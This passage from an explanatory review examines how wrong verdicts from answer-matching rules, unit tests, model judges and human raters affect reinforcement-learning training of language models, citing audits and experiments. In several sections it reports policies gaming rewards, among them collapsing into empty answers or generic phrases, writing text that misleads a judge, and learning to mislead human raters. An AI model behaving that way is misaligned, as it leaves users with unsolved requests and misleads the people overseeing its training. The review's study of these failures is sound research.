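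The same reasoning fits the results when the judge approved wrong answers with "python" only some of the time. At a rate of 50%, the models didn't exploit the keyword and learned almost as well as with a perfect judge. If answers with "python" are nearly always wrong, then at this rate they earn less reward on average than ordinary answers once more than half of the ordinary answers are right. At 80%, learning was much slower, but neither model collapsed completely.

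The evidence for this rule is limited to one model, one run per phrase and a narrow range of frequencies, so "rare" here means about one answer in twenty. Features that are hard to produce on purpose also did less damage. When the judge approved any answer whose length fell within a certain interval, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 0.3 and training was only delayed. The intervals that did the most damage were around the length that the model's answers tended towards anyway.

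Because both quantities depend on the model, the same judge can ruin one model's training without harming another's. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never produced the word "python", so it learned as if the judge were perfect. But it collapsed under near-miss judges that had only stalled the other models, unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them did little to push it toward correct ones.

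### Why a narrower error did more harm

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues cut the near-miss region in half, so that the judge approved wrong answers only above the true value, or only below it. This judge makes strictly fewer errors than the two-sided one on any set of answers, but training with it ended with lower true rewards, especially for OLMo.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the true value is 100 and a learner's answers scatter around whatever value it aims for, with a standard deviation of 5. A judge that accepts anything from 90 to 110 approves about 95% of answers if the learner aims for 100 and fewer if it aims elsewhere, so the best target is the true value. A judge that accepts only 100 to 110 approves 48% of answers aimed at 100 but 68% of those aimed at 105. The second judge therefore rewards a consistent overestimate, while errors in the first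 judge's approvals cancel out. Egashira and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a one-sided range of accepted answers systematically pushes the model towards over- or underestimation.

### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

Errors can also be tied to a particular question. If the answer key is wrong, the checker always rejects the right answer and approves a specific wrong one. Unlike a keyword, that wrong answer is not rewarded on other questions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors of this kind gradually reduce accuracy or do limited damage.

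The random-reward experiments mentioned earlier seemed to show that wrong answer keys hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards, some of them unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
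| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching its most common answer, using only questions where that answer was marked wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin-flip reward has a J of 0, so the theory predicts no improvement on average. The gains were largely confined to Qwen models, and they were small on AIME 2025, which was held after all the models' training data had been collected. On that test, the rewards other than correct answers changed the score by between -0.4 and +4.5 points.

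Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 included Python code, which it could not run. Of these answers, 61% were correct, compared with 28% of the others. Code use rose above 90% with each of the unhelpful rewards, and across all the rewards, questions on which the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58% of the improvement. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but doing the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered that model's score by 22 points.

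They also tried rewarding any answer that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in over 99% of its answers, and its accuracy rose. Almost the same reward had destroyed Qwen3-1.7B's ability to do long sums. Conditional advantage explains the difference. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the conditional advantage of code on MATH-500 was roughly (0.61 - 0.49) / 0.5 = +0.24, ignoring differences in difficulty between questions. On the long sums, answers that used code tended to contain made-up results.

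### Why did coin flips raise scores?

An explanation has to account for why rewards that average out would move the policy in a consistent direction, and why that direction led to higher scores.

Clipping is one possible explanation for why rewards assigned by coin flip can improve a model. With a typical limit of 20% on increases in a token's probability, a token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach the limit, because 1.2 × 0.85 is more than 1, but one with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, coin-flip rewards gave a gain of about 21 points with clipping but no reliable gain without it, although some unclipped runs improved by chance. The current version of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, presents clipping as the explanation.

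Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the coin-flip training and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it could get worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. That calculation isn't decisive, because ordinary updates from coin flips point in random directions and tend to cancel out, while a small bias in one direction adds up. The improvement in some unclipped runs is better evidence that clipping isn't the whole explanation.

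Both sides accept that clipping makes the policy's answers less varied. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found this effect in many model families and describes it as what consistently drives training on random rewards. But Chen and colleagues saw accuracy rise in unclipped runs whose answers became more varied, and found that less variety didn't guarantee better answers.

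One possible explanation for the higher scores is that the model had memorised test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the completion test mentioned earlier, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of questions, the model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

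Wu and colleagues then trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have seen before. Correct rewards led to steady improvement. Coin-flip rewards made training unstable with little or no gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. The correct reward measured closeness to the true value because exact matches were too rare, so the experiment didn't purely test yes-or-no rewards. They also found that the untrained model scored much better on MATH-500 without the official chat template, the standard text placed around each question. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to that higher score.

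Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside Qwen. As training on incorrect rewards progressed, Qwen assigned higher probabilities to MATH-500 answers but lower probabilities to the full text, including the questions. Llama and OLMo models assigned lower probabilities to both. Yan and colleagues could raise or lower Qwen's scores on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain units in its middle layers. Training also raised Qwen's LiveMathBench score slightly, but Qwen improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that this smaller gain came from better formatting and from abilities the model already had.

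Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the questions at hand. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) proposes a similar hypothesis, measuring strength by the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. Chen and colleagues used coin-flip rewards without clipping to train a version of Llama already trained on a stronger model's answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150. It made comparable gains with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less, even though its training data might also have included the test. With harder training questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved, but two stronger models did.

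Memory alone doesn't easily explain these results. However, Chen and colleagues describe the models behind the improved Llama as contaminated on MATH-500 too, so its gains don't rule memory out. Their theory also doesn't explain what makes the model better. If n of a group's G answers are right, they show that coin flips reduce the right answers' total advantage by an average of n(G - n) / G, before dividing by the standard deviation. This loss is small when nearly all answers are right, which helps explain why strong models train more smoothly. But it equals the entire advantage that correct marks would have given those answers, so on average they are left with none.

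Wu and colleagues reject the strength explanation because Qwen is good at mathematics but didn't improve on new arithmetic problems. This evidence is inconclusive because the model was much weaker on long calculations than on short ones. A decisive test would use new questions that the model already answers well. Until then, the best-supported view is that coin-flip rewards can amplify existing habits, including writing code, recalling answers and using the expected format. Whether this raises the score depends on the model and the test, and gains on new questions have mostly been small.

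### Wrong labels that were right

Shao and colleagues suggested that the gain from incorrect labels arose because many were close to the right answer, or because they worked like a reward for correct formatting. Another explanation is that some of the labels were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 chosen at random and found that 8 were correct. In some cases the official key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the checker failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

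They then used GPT-5 Pro to find all valid answers to each problem, compared these with the labels, and had GPT-5 look for matches that the comparison program had missed. This removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels and left 12,769 problems. A manual check of 100 of the remaining labels found none that were correct.

With the cleaned set, wrong labels lowered scores by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC (another mathematics competition) compared with correct labels. The gap on MATH-500 had been 5 points in the original experiment. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, and there was no threshold below which wrong labels were harmless.

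Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid, but their correction explains only part of them. It can't affect the coin-flip result, which used no labels. Even a model trained on labels confirmed to be wrong did slightly better on its first attempt than the untrained model, though its score was similar to or below that of a model rewarded for giving a boxed answer. With several attempts per problem, however, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's, so it could solve a narrower range of problems.

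### Why a model's own mistakes make bad labels

All of these wrong labels were mistakes that the untrained model had made. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and other wrong answers the rest of the time. If the key lists the 40% answer as correct, the judge rejects every right answer (b = 1) and approves 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%, of the wrong ones. J is therefore -0.57 for this question, and training pushes the model towards the mistake. If the key instead lists a wrong answer that the model gives only 1% of the time, that answer would appear in 15% of groups of 16 answers. If it never appears, the question has no direct effect on training. Using the model's most common mistake as the key therefore makes the error as easy as possible to learn.

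Zhu and Kang call the result a confirmation bias loop. The model received 149% more reward on average with the wrong labels than with correct ones, because it could reproduce answers it already tended to give. Its answers also became less varied, so it had fewer chances to find better ones.

Random labels did more harm, although this account predicts that they should do less. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as answer keys, the trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained level. One possible reason is that GRPO greatly amplifies rare matches. If one answer in a group of 16 matches by luck, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, compared with 1 when half the group matches. Their learning rate, ten times that of Chen and colleagues, may have made this worse. The effect of a wrong label thus depends on the training setup as well as on how often the model already gives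 that answer.

### Correcting human errors in a training set

The mathematics labels were deliberately wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that ordinary human errors did similar harm. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. One researcher corrected each example and another checked the correction. They found errors in 372 examples (62%).

Training five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the corrected examples instead of the originals then raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points on a test set whose own errors other researchers had fixed. This evidence is more realistic than planted errors can provide, but it compares a mostly wrong training set with an almost entirely right one, so it doesn't show how much a few wrong keys would lower accuracy.

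## Audits: how accurate real judges are

Experiments with planted errors show how a given mistake affects training, but not how often real judges make it. An audit measures this by collecting outcomes, using a more trustworthy method (the reference standard) to label them good or bad, and comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels. The measured error rates depend on the judge, the choice of outcomes, and the quality of the reference standard.

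In the table below, the figures for answer-matching rules come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Those for model judges come mainly from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Gupta and Joshi compiled the figures for unit tests, the reward model and the rubric judge from other studies. The students in the table taught a simulated robot to do backflips in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

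| Judge | Outcomes judged | Reference standard | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five students | Pairs of robot clips | An expert's reward function | Nearly 40% of choices differ |
| Three answer-matching rules | Mathematics answers from one strong open model | GPT-4o, comparing each answer with the key | b = 5–22%; about 99–100% of approvals correct |
| The same three rules | General-science answers from the same model | As above | b = 42–65%; 98–100% of approvals correct |
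| Another answer-matching rule | 226,000 mathematics answers that it had rejected | Two language models that both had to approve | 38.5% of rejections wrong |
| Original tests for MBPP, about 3 per task | Programs from an untrained model | About 105 extra tests per task | Approve 15.3% of programs that the extra tests reject |
| Tests for SWE-bench Verified | Software patches | Patches known to be wrong | A wrong patch passes on 28.5% of sampled tasks |
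| Qwen2.5-72B, without an answer key | Wrong mathematics answers from a weaker and a stronger model | Answer key | a = 32% (weaker), 83% (stronger) |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Right answers and deliberately corrupted ones | Known from the construction | a = 2.0%, b = 39.2% |
| A weak rubric judge | Responses scored against lists of criteria | A panel of frontier models | Medicine: a = 10.3%, b = 6.8%; science: a = 19.8%, b = 4.4% |
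| Nine model judges | 1,000 sentence pairs with three possible labels | Majority of 100 people | Each judge wrong on 28–36% |
| The same nine judges | 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench | Known better response | Majority vote wrong on 7.3% |

The model judges date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

### Agreement between human raters

Human preferences usually come without an answer key, so the easiest thing to measure is how often raters agree. Two independent raters who are each correct with probability p agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

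p² + (1 - p)².

If two raters agree on 73% of comparisons, solving for their accuracy p gives about 84% or 16%. Both values fit because two raters who are each wrong 84% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 84% of the time.

The 84% figure depends on the raters making their mistakes independently. If their errors have correlation c, they agree with probability 1 - 2p(1 - p)(1 - c). With c = 0.2, 73% agreement implies an accuracy of 79%. With c = 0.39, the average that Kohli measured between model judges, it implies only 67%. With c = 0.46, both raters could be right half the time and still agree on 73% of comparisons, because they would tend to err on the same ones.

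Estimating a rater's accuracy from agreement with an expert must also allow for the expert's mistakes. If an expert is right 90% of the time and a rater agrees with the expert on 73% of comparisons, the rater is right about 79% of the time, again assuming independent errors.

The calculation also assumes that every comparison has a right answer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, asks which is better, and points out that trainers turn to preferences when there is no right answer. Suppose 54% of pairs are true ties and the interface forces a choice. Two raters who choose at random on the ties and are always right on the other pairs will agree on half of the ties and all of the rest, which is 27% + 46% = 73% of comparisons. This is the same agreement rate as before, although neither rater has made a mistake.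 Some interfaces avoid this by allowing ties, but the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude did not. Lambert lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question about preference data.

Where right answers exist, human accuracy varies with the task. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on individual steps of mathematics solutions, are wrong. Comparing a final answer with a key is much easier. Huang and colleagues had two people do this for 1,000 answers and compared their verdicts with GPT-4o's, which were the reference standard for the rules. Cohen's kappa was 0.93. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieve. If both approve 80% of answers, chance alone produces 68% agreement, so a kappa of 0.93 means that they agree on about 98%.

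### Answer-matching rules

Rules rarely approve a wrong mathematics answer, but they reject many correct ones. In one case that Huang and colleagues collected, the answer key gives an angle as π/4, the model answers 45°, and the rule rejects it. The simplest of their three rules, which mainly compares strings, rejected 22% of correct answers on the hardest mathematics set. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, rejected 12% and 14%. All three did far worse on general science, where answers take more varied forms.

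The figures for approvals are precision, the share of approved answers that are right. High precision doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that are approved, because precision also depends on how many of the answers were right. One rule had a precision of 98.8% and missed 12.3% of right answers on the most difficult set. If 70% of the answers there were right, the false-positive rate would be about 2.5%. If 95% were right, it would be about 20%, because the few wrong approvals would come from far fewer wrong answers.

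The abstract of *TinyV* describes the 38.5% figure as a share of all the model's responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones. The model gave four answers to each of about 250,000 questions, or roughly a million in total. If nearly all the answers outside the rejected group were right and approved, the 87,000 mistaken rejections would put b at about 10%. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues found a similar figure, 10.4%, for a rule on MATH-500. A manual check of 200 of the rejections that the audit labelled mistaken found that 199 were indeed mistaken. The audit may still have missed some mistaken rejections, because it counted a right answer only if both models recognised it.

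Many of these errors come from trivial details of the software. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection was a mistake. Four rule set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle. Two of them were configurations of the same library, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Real answers don't contain these variations in the same proportions, so accepting 53.8% of the rewrites doesn't mean that b would be 46% in training.

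Another set-up never rejected a rewrite that it could process, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of rewrites. If a trainer treats a missing verdict as a rejection, these crashes become false negatives. The same set-up allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. Xin found that it rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and approved every one when the key was 10,000 or more. These false positives are systematic, which the average approval rate of 16% does not show, and they are much like the near-miss errors that Egashira and colleagues planted.

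### Unit tests

A wrong program passes a set of unit tests if it fails only on inputs the tests don't cover. These false positives are systematic, because the same wrong program passes the same tests every time.

Adding tests exposes some of the wrong programs that the original tests reward, but the extra tests can be wrong too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original MBPP tests during training but failed the extra ones. Only about 48% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The shares for two other model families were 45% and 63%. Counting every program that fails the extra tests as wrong would therefore considerably overstate how many wrong programs the original tests rewarded.

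The SWE-bench figure measures how many tasks have a gap in their tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Rajan (2026) in which an automated attacker searched for wrong patches that would pass. It succeeded on 18.4% of tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. The tests for a task with a gap may still reject nearly every wrong patch that a model would ordinarily write, so a could be much lower than these percentages. The gap matters if training leads the policy to write patches that exploit it.

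Tests can also reject good programs. When language models wrote new tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the correct patch. A formal proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the problem its author had in mind.

### Model judges

Model judges tend to approve too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that a model judge on MATH-500 had a false positive rate of a = 33.6% and a false negative rate of b = 16.2%, which gives a J of about 0.50. Cai and colleagues' rule made no false positives on the same benchmark, and its J was about 0.90. Some model judges also approve empty or irrelevant answers under certain conditions, and ordinary test samples may not reveal this.

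AceMath-7B-RM was an exception to this tendency. It approved few wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones, for a J of 0.59. However, the wrong answers it judged were artificial corruptions, and natural mistakes may be harder to spot.

A judge can also be much more accurate on a full set of answers than on the doubtful ones. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the answer key and asked it to judge answers to the most difficult mathematics set. Across all answers, 98% of its approvals were correct and it recognised 88% of right answers. On the answers that a rule had already rejected, those figures fell to 64% and 34%. These lower figures are the relevant ones for a designer who plans to use a model judge as a second opinion after a rule.

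### Judges that make the same mistakes

Kohli measured how much errors overlap among nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. For each pair of sentences, each model judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for correlated votes given earlier, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more such judges could not raise this above about 2.6.

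The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. Variation in the pairs' ambiguity explained only a small part of the shortfall. Using models from different companies made little difference, since the three most correlated pairs of judges each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

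The reference standard for this task is open to question because at least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label on only 17.9% of the sentence pairs. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore be defensible minority readings. But the correlation was 0.44 on RewardBench, where each pair has a definite better response. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of those pairs, and the best single judge was right on 95.5%.

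Kohli estimates that ten people's votes are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three sentence tasks. The comparison favours people because the reference is the majority view of the same population.

Shared errors also weaken audits that use models as the reference. If a panel of frontier models makes the same mistake as the rubric judge it is checking, the audit counts the mistake as a correct verdict. The judge's measured error rates could therefore be too low.

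Errors can also be correlated across answers rather than judges. Gupta and Joshi cite another audit by Xin, in which a rule's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same question, partly because some questions are harder. Real errors of this kind are therefore more correlated than the single-answer flips in the earlier experiments, but less correlated than the whole-group flips.

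### Stronger models and harder questions

A judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models judge one another's answers without an answer key, on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 problems in other fields. The earlier example comes from this study, in which Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate rose from 0.32 on wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 0.83 on those from Qwen3-32B. Both rates cover the same problems, on which every model had made at least one mistake, so harder questions for the stronger model don't explain the rise.

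Weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while a strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues checked this explanation with a separate model and found that surface errors became less common as models improved.

Question difficulty mainly affects how well judges recognize right answers. The same judge rejected about half of the right answers on the hardest problems and hardly any on the easiest. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a judge that makes an error in its own solution may reject a right answer. On hard problems, 39% of the mistaken rejections contained such an error. The rate at which judges caught wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

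A more capable judge helps most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the two success rates, 1 - a and 1 - b, levelled off at around 65% even for the best judges. This average equals (1 + J) / 2, so J was about 0.3. On hard natural-language reasoning problems, the average fell below 50%, which makes J negative. Theory predicts that training on those verdicts would make the policy worse.

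Huang and colleagues found that rules rejected more correct answers from stronger models, probably because those models solve problems whose answers are complicated to write down. As a policy improves, a rule may therefore make more false negatives, while a model judge without an answer key makes more false positives.

Choosing hard questions for training can also concentrate a judge's errors. The *TinyV* experiments used questions that models had rarely passed, in some cases probably because the rule rejected right answers. During training, about 20% of all sampled answers were right answers that the rule rejected. By the end, after 96 answers per question, the rule had rejected at least one right answer to around half of the questions. This share is cumulative and can only rise, so it isn't evidence that the rule was getting worse.

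### What an audit can predict about training

An audit on a fixed sample can show where false positives will occur. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs for each MBPP task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Tasks ranked by this count closely matched their ranking by wrongly rewarded programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* stresses that the count predicts exposure to errors, not how much harm they do.

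A judge's overall accuracy roughly indicates whether training with it will help. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while those at 92% or more improved it. Overall accuracy is less useful for choosing between similar judges. Huang and colleagues trained a small model judge to be more accurate on a fixed sample, and the policy then learned to exploit the judge, which it had not done with the less accurate original.

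A modest sample can easily miss rare errors. Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's answers are of a wrong but convincing type that the judge nearly always approves. A random sample of 200 answers has an 82% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance. Training samples far more answers than an audit of this size, and it makes any rewarded type more common.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a and b on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and searching for answers that fool a model judge. The measurement at the end can reveal errors that were too rare to appear at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the training record is generally not enough, so the later measurement still needs an independent source of right answers.

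## Training on real judges, in the laboratory and in products

Finding out whether a policy will come to rely on a judge's errors takes a training run, because an audit can only list the errors. Researchers have trained policies on ordinary unit tests, model judges and simulated users, and OpenAI has described two cases from ChatGPT.

### Unit tests with gaps

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two ways of training the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 MBPP problems. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests. The other's reward depended only on the much larger set of extra tests used to audit the originals. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs of 400 steps with no KL penalty. Zhang preregistered the main question of whether training on the original tests would lower the model's score on new problems by 1.5 points or more.

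The model trained on the original tests collected 8.4 points more reward during training than the comparison model, but it scored only 0.2 points lower on 292 new problems graded with extra tests. The 90% interval for that difference runs from 0.4 points ahead to 0.7 points behind. Part of the 8.4-point gap did not come from wrong code, since only about half of the apparent false positives were actually wrong.

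The result is reassuring, but training helped little with either set of tests. Both versions gained less than 3 points on new MBPP problems and less than 2 on a second collection, HumanEval+. The interval includes a loss of 0.7 points, which would be about a third of the average gain.

The share of false positives among rewarded programs hardly changed, going from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, even though the reward sometimes favoured them strongly. In 12% of the groups with at least one approved program, every approved program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to false positives. Zhang concludes that the tests let through mistakes the model was already making rather than causing new ones. Untrained models made the same mistakes. On the problem that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were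 different from one another, so the policy hadn't settled on one wrong program that passed the tests.

A planted keyword earned reward on every question, whereas a gap in one problem's tests rewards a mistake that usually earns nothing on other problems. These gaps don't average out as random flips do, but they did little measurable harm because the policy had no general way to exploit them.

A more capable model might find one, for example by learning which cases short test sets tend to leave out. Zhang tested only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short programs. The 800-step runs used two other models, and only one of those tests was sensitive enough to be informative. The test on the other model, Llama-3.2-1B, would have missed a rise of four percentage points in the share of false positives about 63% of the time.

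### Model judges

A model judge reads every answer in much the same way, so a single weakness can pay on every question. The small judge in the experiment by Plesner and colleagues, whose rewards kept rising while the policy's programs got worse, is one example. Gupta and Joshi collect several others:

| Judge | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| A model giving yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics | 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, within about 170 steps |
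| A model with a weakness for generic opening phrases | 94% of outputs became one such phrase |
| A model built to score single steps of reasoning, used on whole answers | Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% |
| A weak model scoring medical answers against a list of criteria | The share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% |
| The policy's own majority answer | The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while observed reward kept rising |

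In the last row there is no separate judge. The policy answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. In one study, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because the wrong answers were scattered. They rarely matched a wrong majority, so most of them correctly earned no reward. As training makes the answers more alike, more wrong answers match a wrong majority and earn a reward, and the rewards lose this accuracy.

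A better judge doesn't make up for incomplete criteria. In training with a strong judge of medical answers, the share of credit given wrongly showed no upward trend. But other judges, who compared answers without seeing the criteria, preferred the untrained model's answer to the trained model's on 78% of prompts.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before giving a verdict are harder to fool. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. Each small judge then supplied the reward for three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which trained for up to 1,200 steps on general requests such as writing tasks. The policies earned nearly the highest possible reward from almost every judge. What differed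 was how the reference judge scored them:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge before training | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each request | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the reference judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Rose to a high level |
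| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement here is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does. It didn't predict the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement led to a bad result, and two judges with an alpha of 0.86 led to opposite results. Among the judges without reasoning, larger ones only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

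Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from one of the policies in the last two rows and found that, despite its apparent success, it consistently failed to do what the user had asked. It had learned to write text that misled the judge about what the request allowed and how good the response was. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against this didn't help. The policy had therefore learned to exploit a weakness in the reference judge, although it had trained only on a smaller imitation of that judge. A plausible reason is that a judge trained on another judge's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses.

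The trick also worked on a judge not used in the experiment. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. A policy trained on pairwise verdicts, where the judge only picks the better of two answers, scored about 91% on creative writing and 86% on the technical prompts. The other two policies trained on scores did less well on the benchmark, so the exploit carries over better from some starting models than from others.

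The reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then increased sharply, probably when the policies found the exploit. So a run that ended at step 500 would have shown a modest improvement and nothing suspicious.

### Human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether people can be misled in the same way. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Having people judge every answer during training would have cost too much, so the reward came from a substitute for human judgement. For the stories, they used a reward model fitted to human judgements, either general preferences between chatbots or ratings of answers to this kind of question. For the programs, they used the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked code with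 a few simple tests of their own. After training, 35 paid readers and 10 students judged the answers, with up to 3 minutes per story question and 10 per program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, in points | Raters' false-positive rate, before and after | Raters' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
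| Stories, ratings for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The answers hardly became more correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical paper, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with general preferences. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the rise. Raters spent at least as long on the later answers, so carelessness can't explain it either. In the second row, they did worse than a coin flip on those answers. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward. Those models became more correct, and their mistakes misled raters far less often.

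Many later papers cite this as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback produces misleading models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that reading. They found that the training code had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o, which they used to check the examples, judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. In their rerun of the original set-up, the model ended up choosing the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Because it could neither work out the right answer nor earn a reward for it, training could improve only the quality of its arguments.

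Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-preference experiment with full stories, a newer model that could read them, and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their results don't quite support this. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall as the observed reward rose. The change of model or prompt must therefore have made some difference too.

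The critics also reran only one of the three settings and had no human raters. The programming result is the hardest to attribute to flaws in the setup. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, but in the LessWrong version of the critique, they concede that it would be somewhat surprising if such flaws accounted for most of that effect. In a reply on the same page, the original team argues that truncating long texts is common practice and that hiding the story imitates a rater with no time to read it. Some real supervision is like that, but this is a narrower claim than the paper's, which presented the training as standard. The experiment is best read as showing what can happen when neither the policy nor the judge has the information needed to recognise a right answer.

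### Thumbs up and thumbs down

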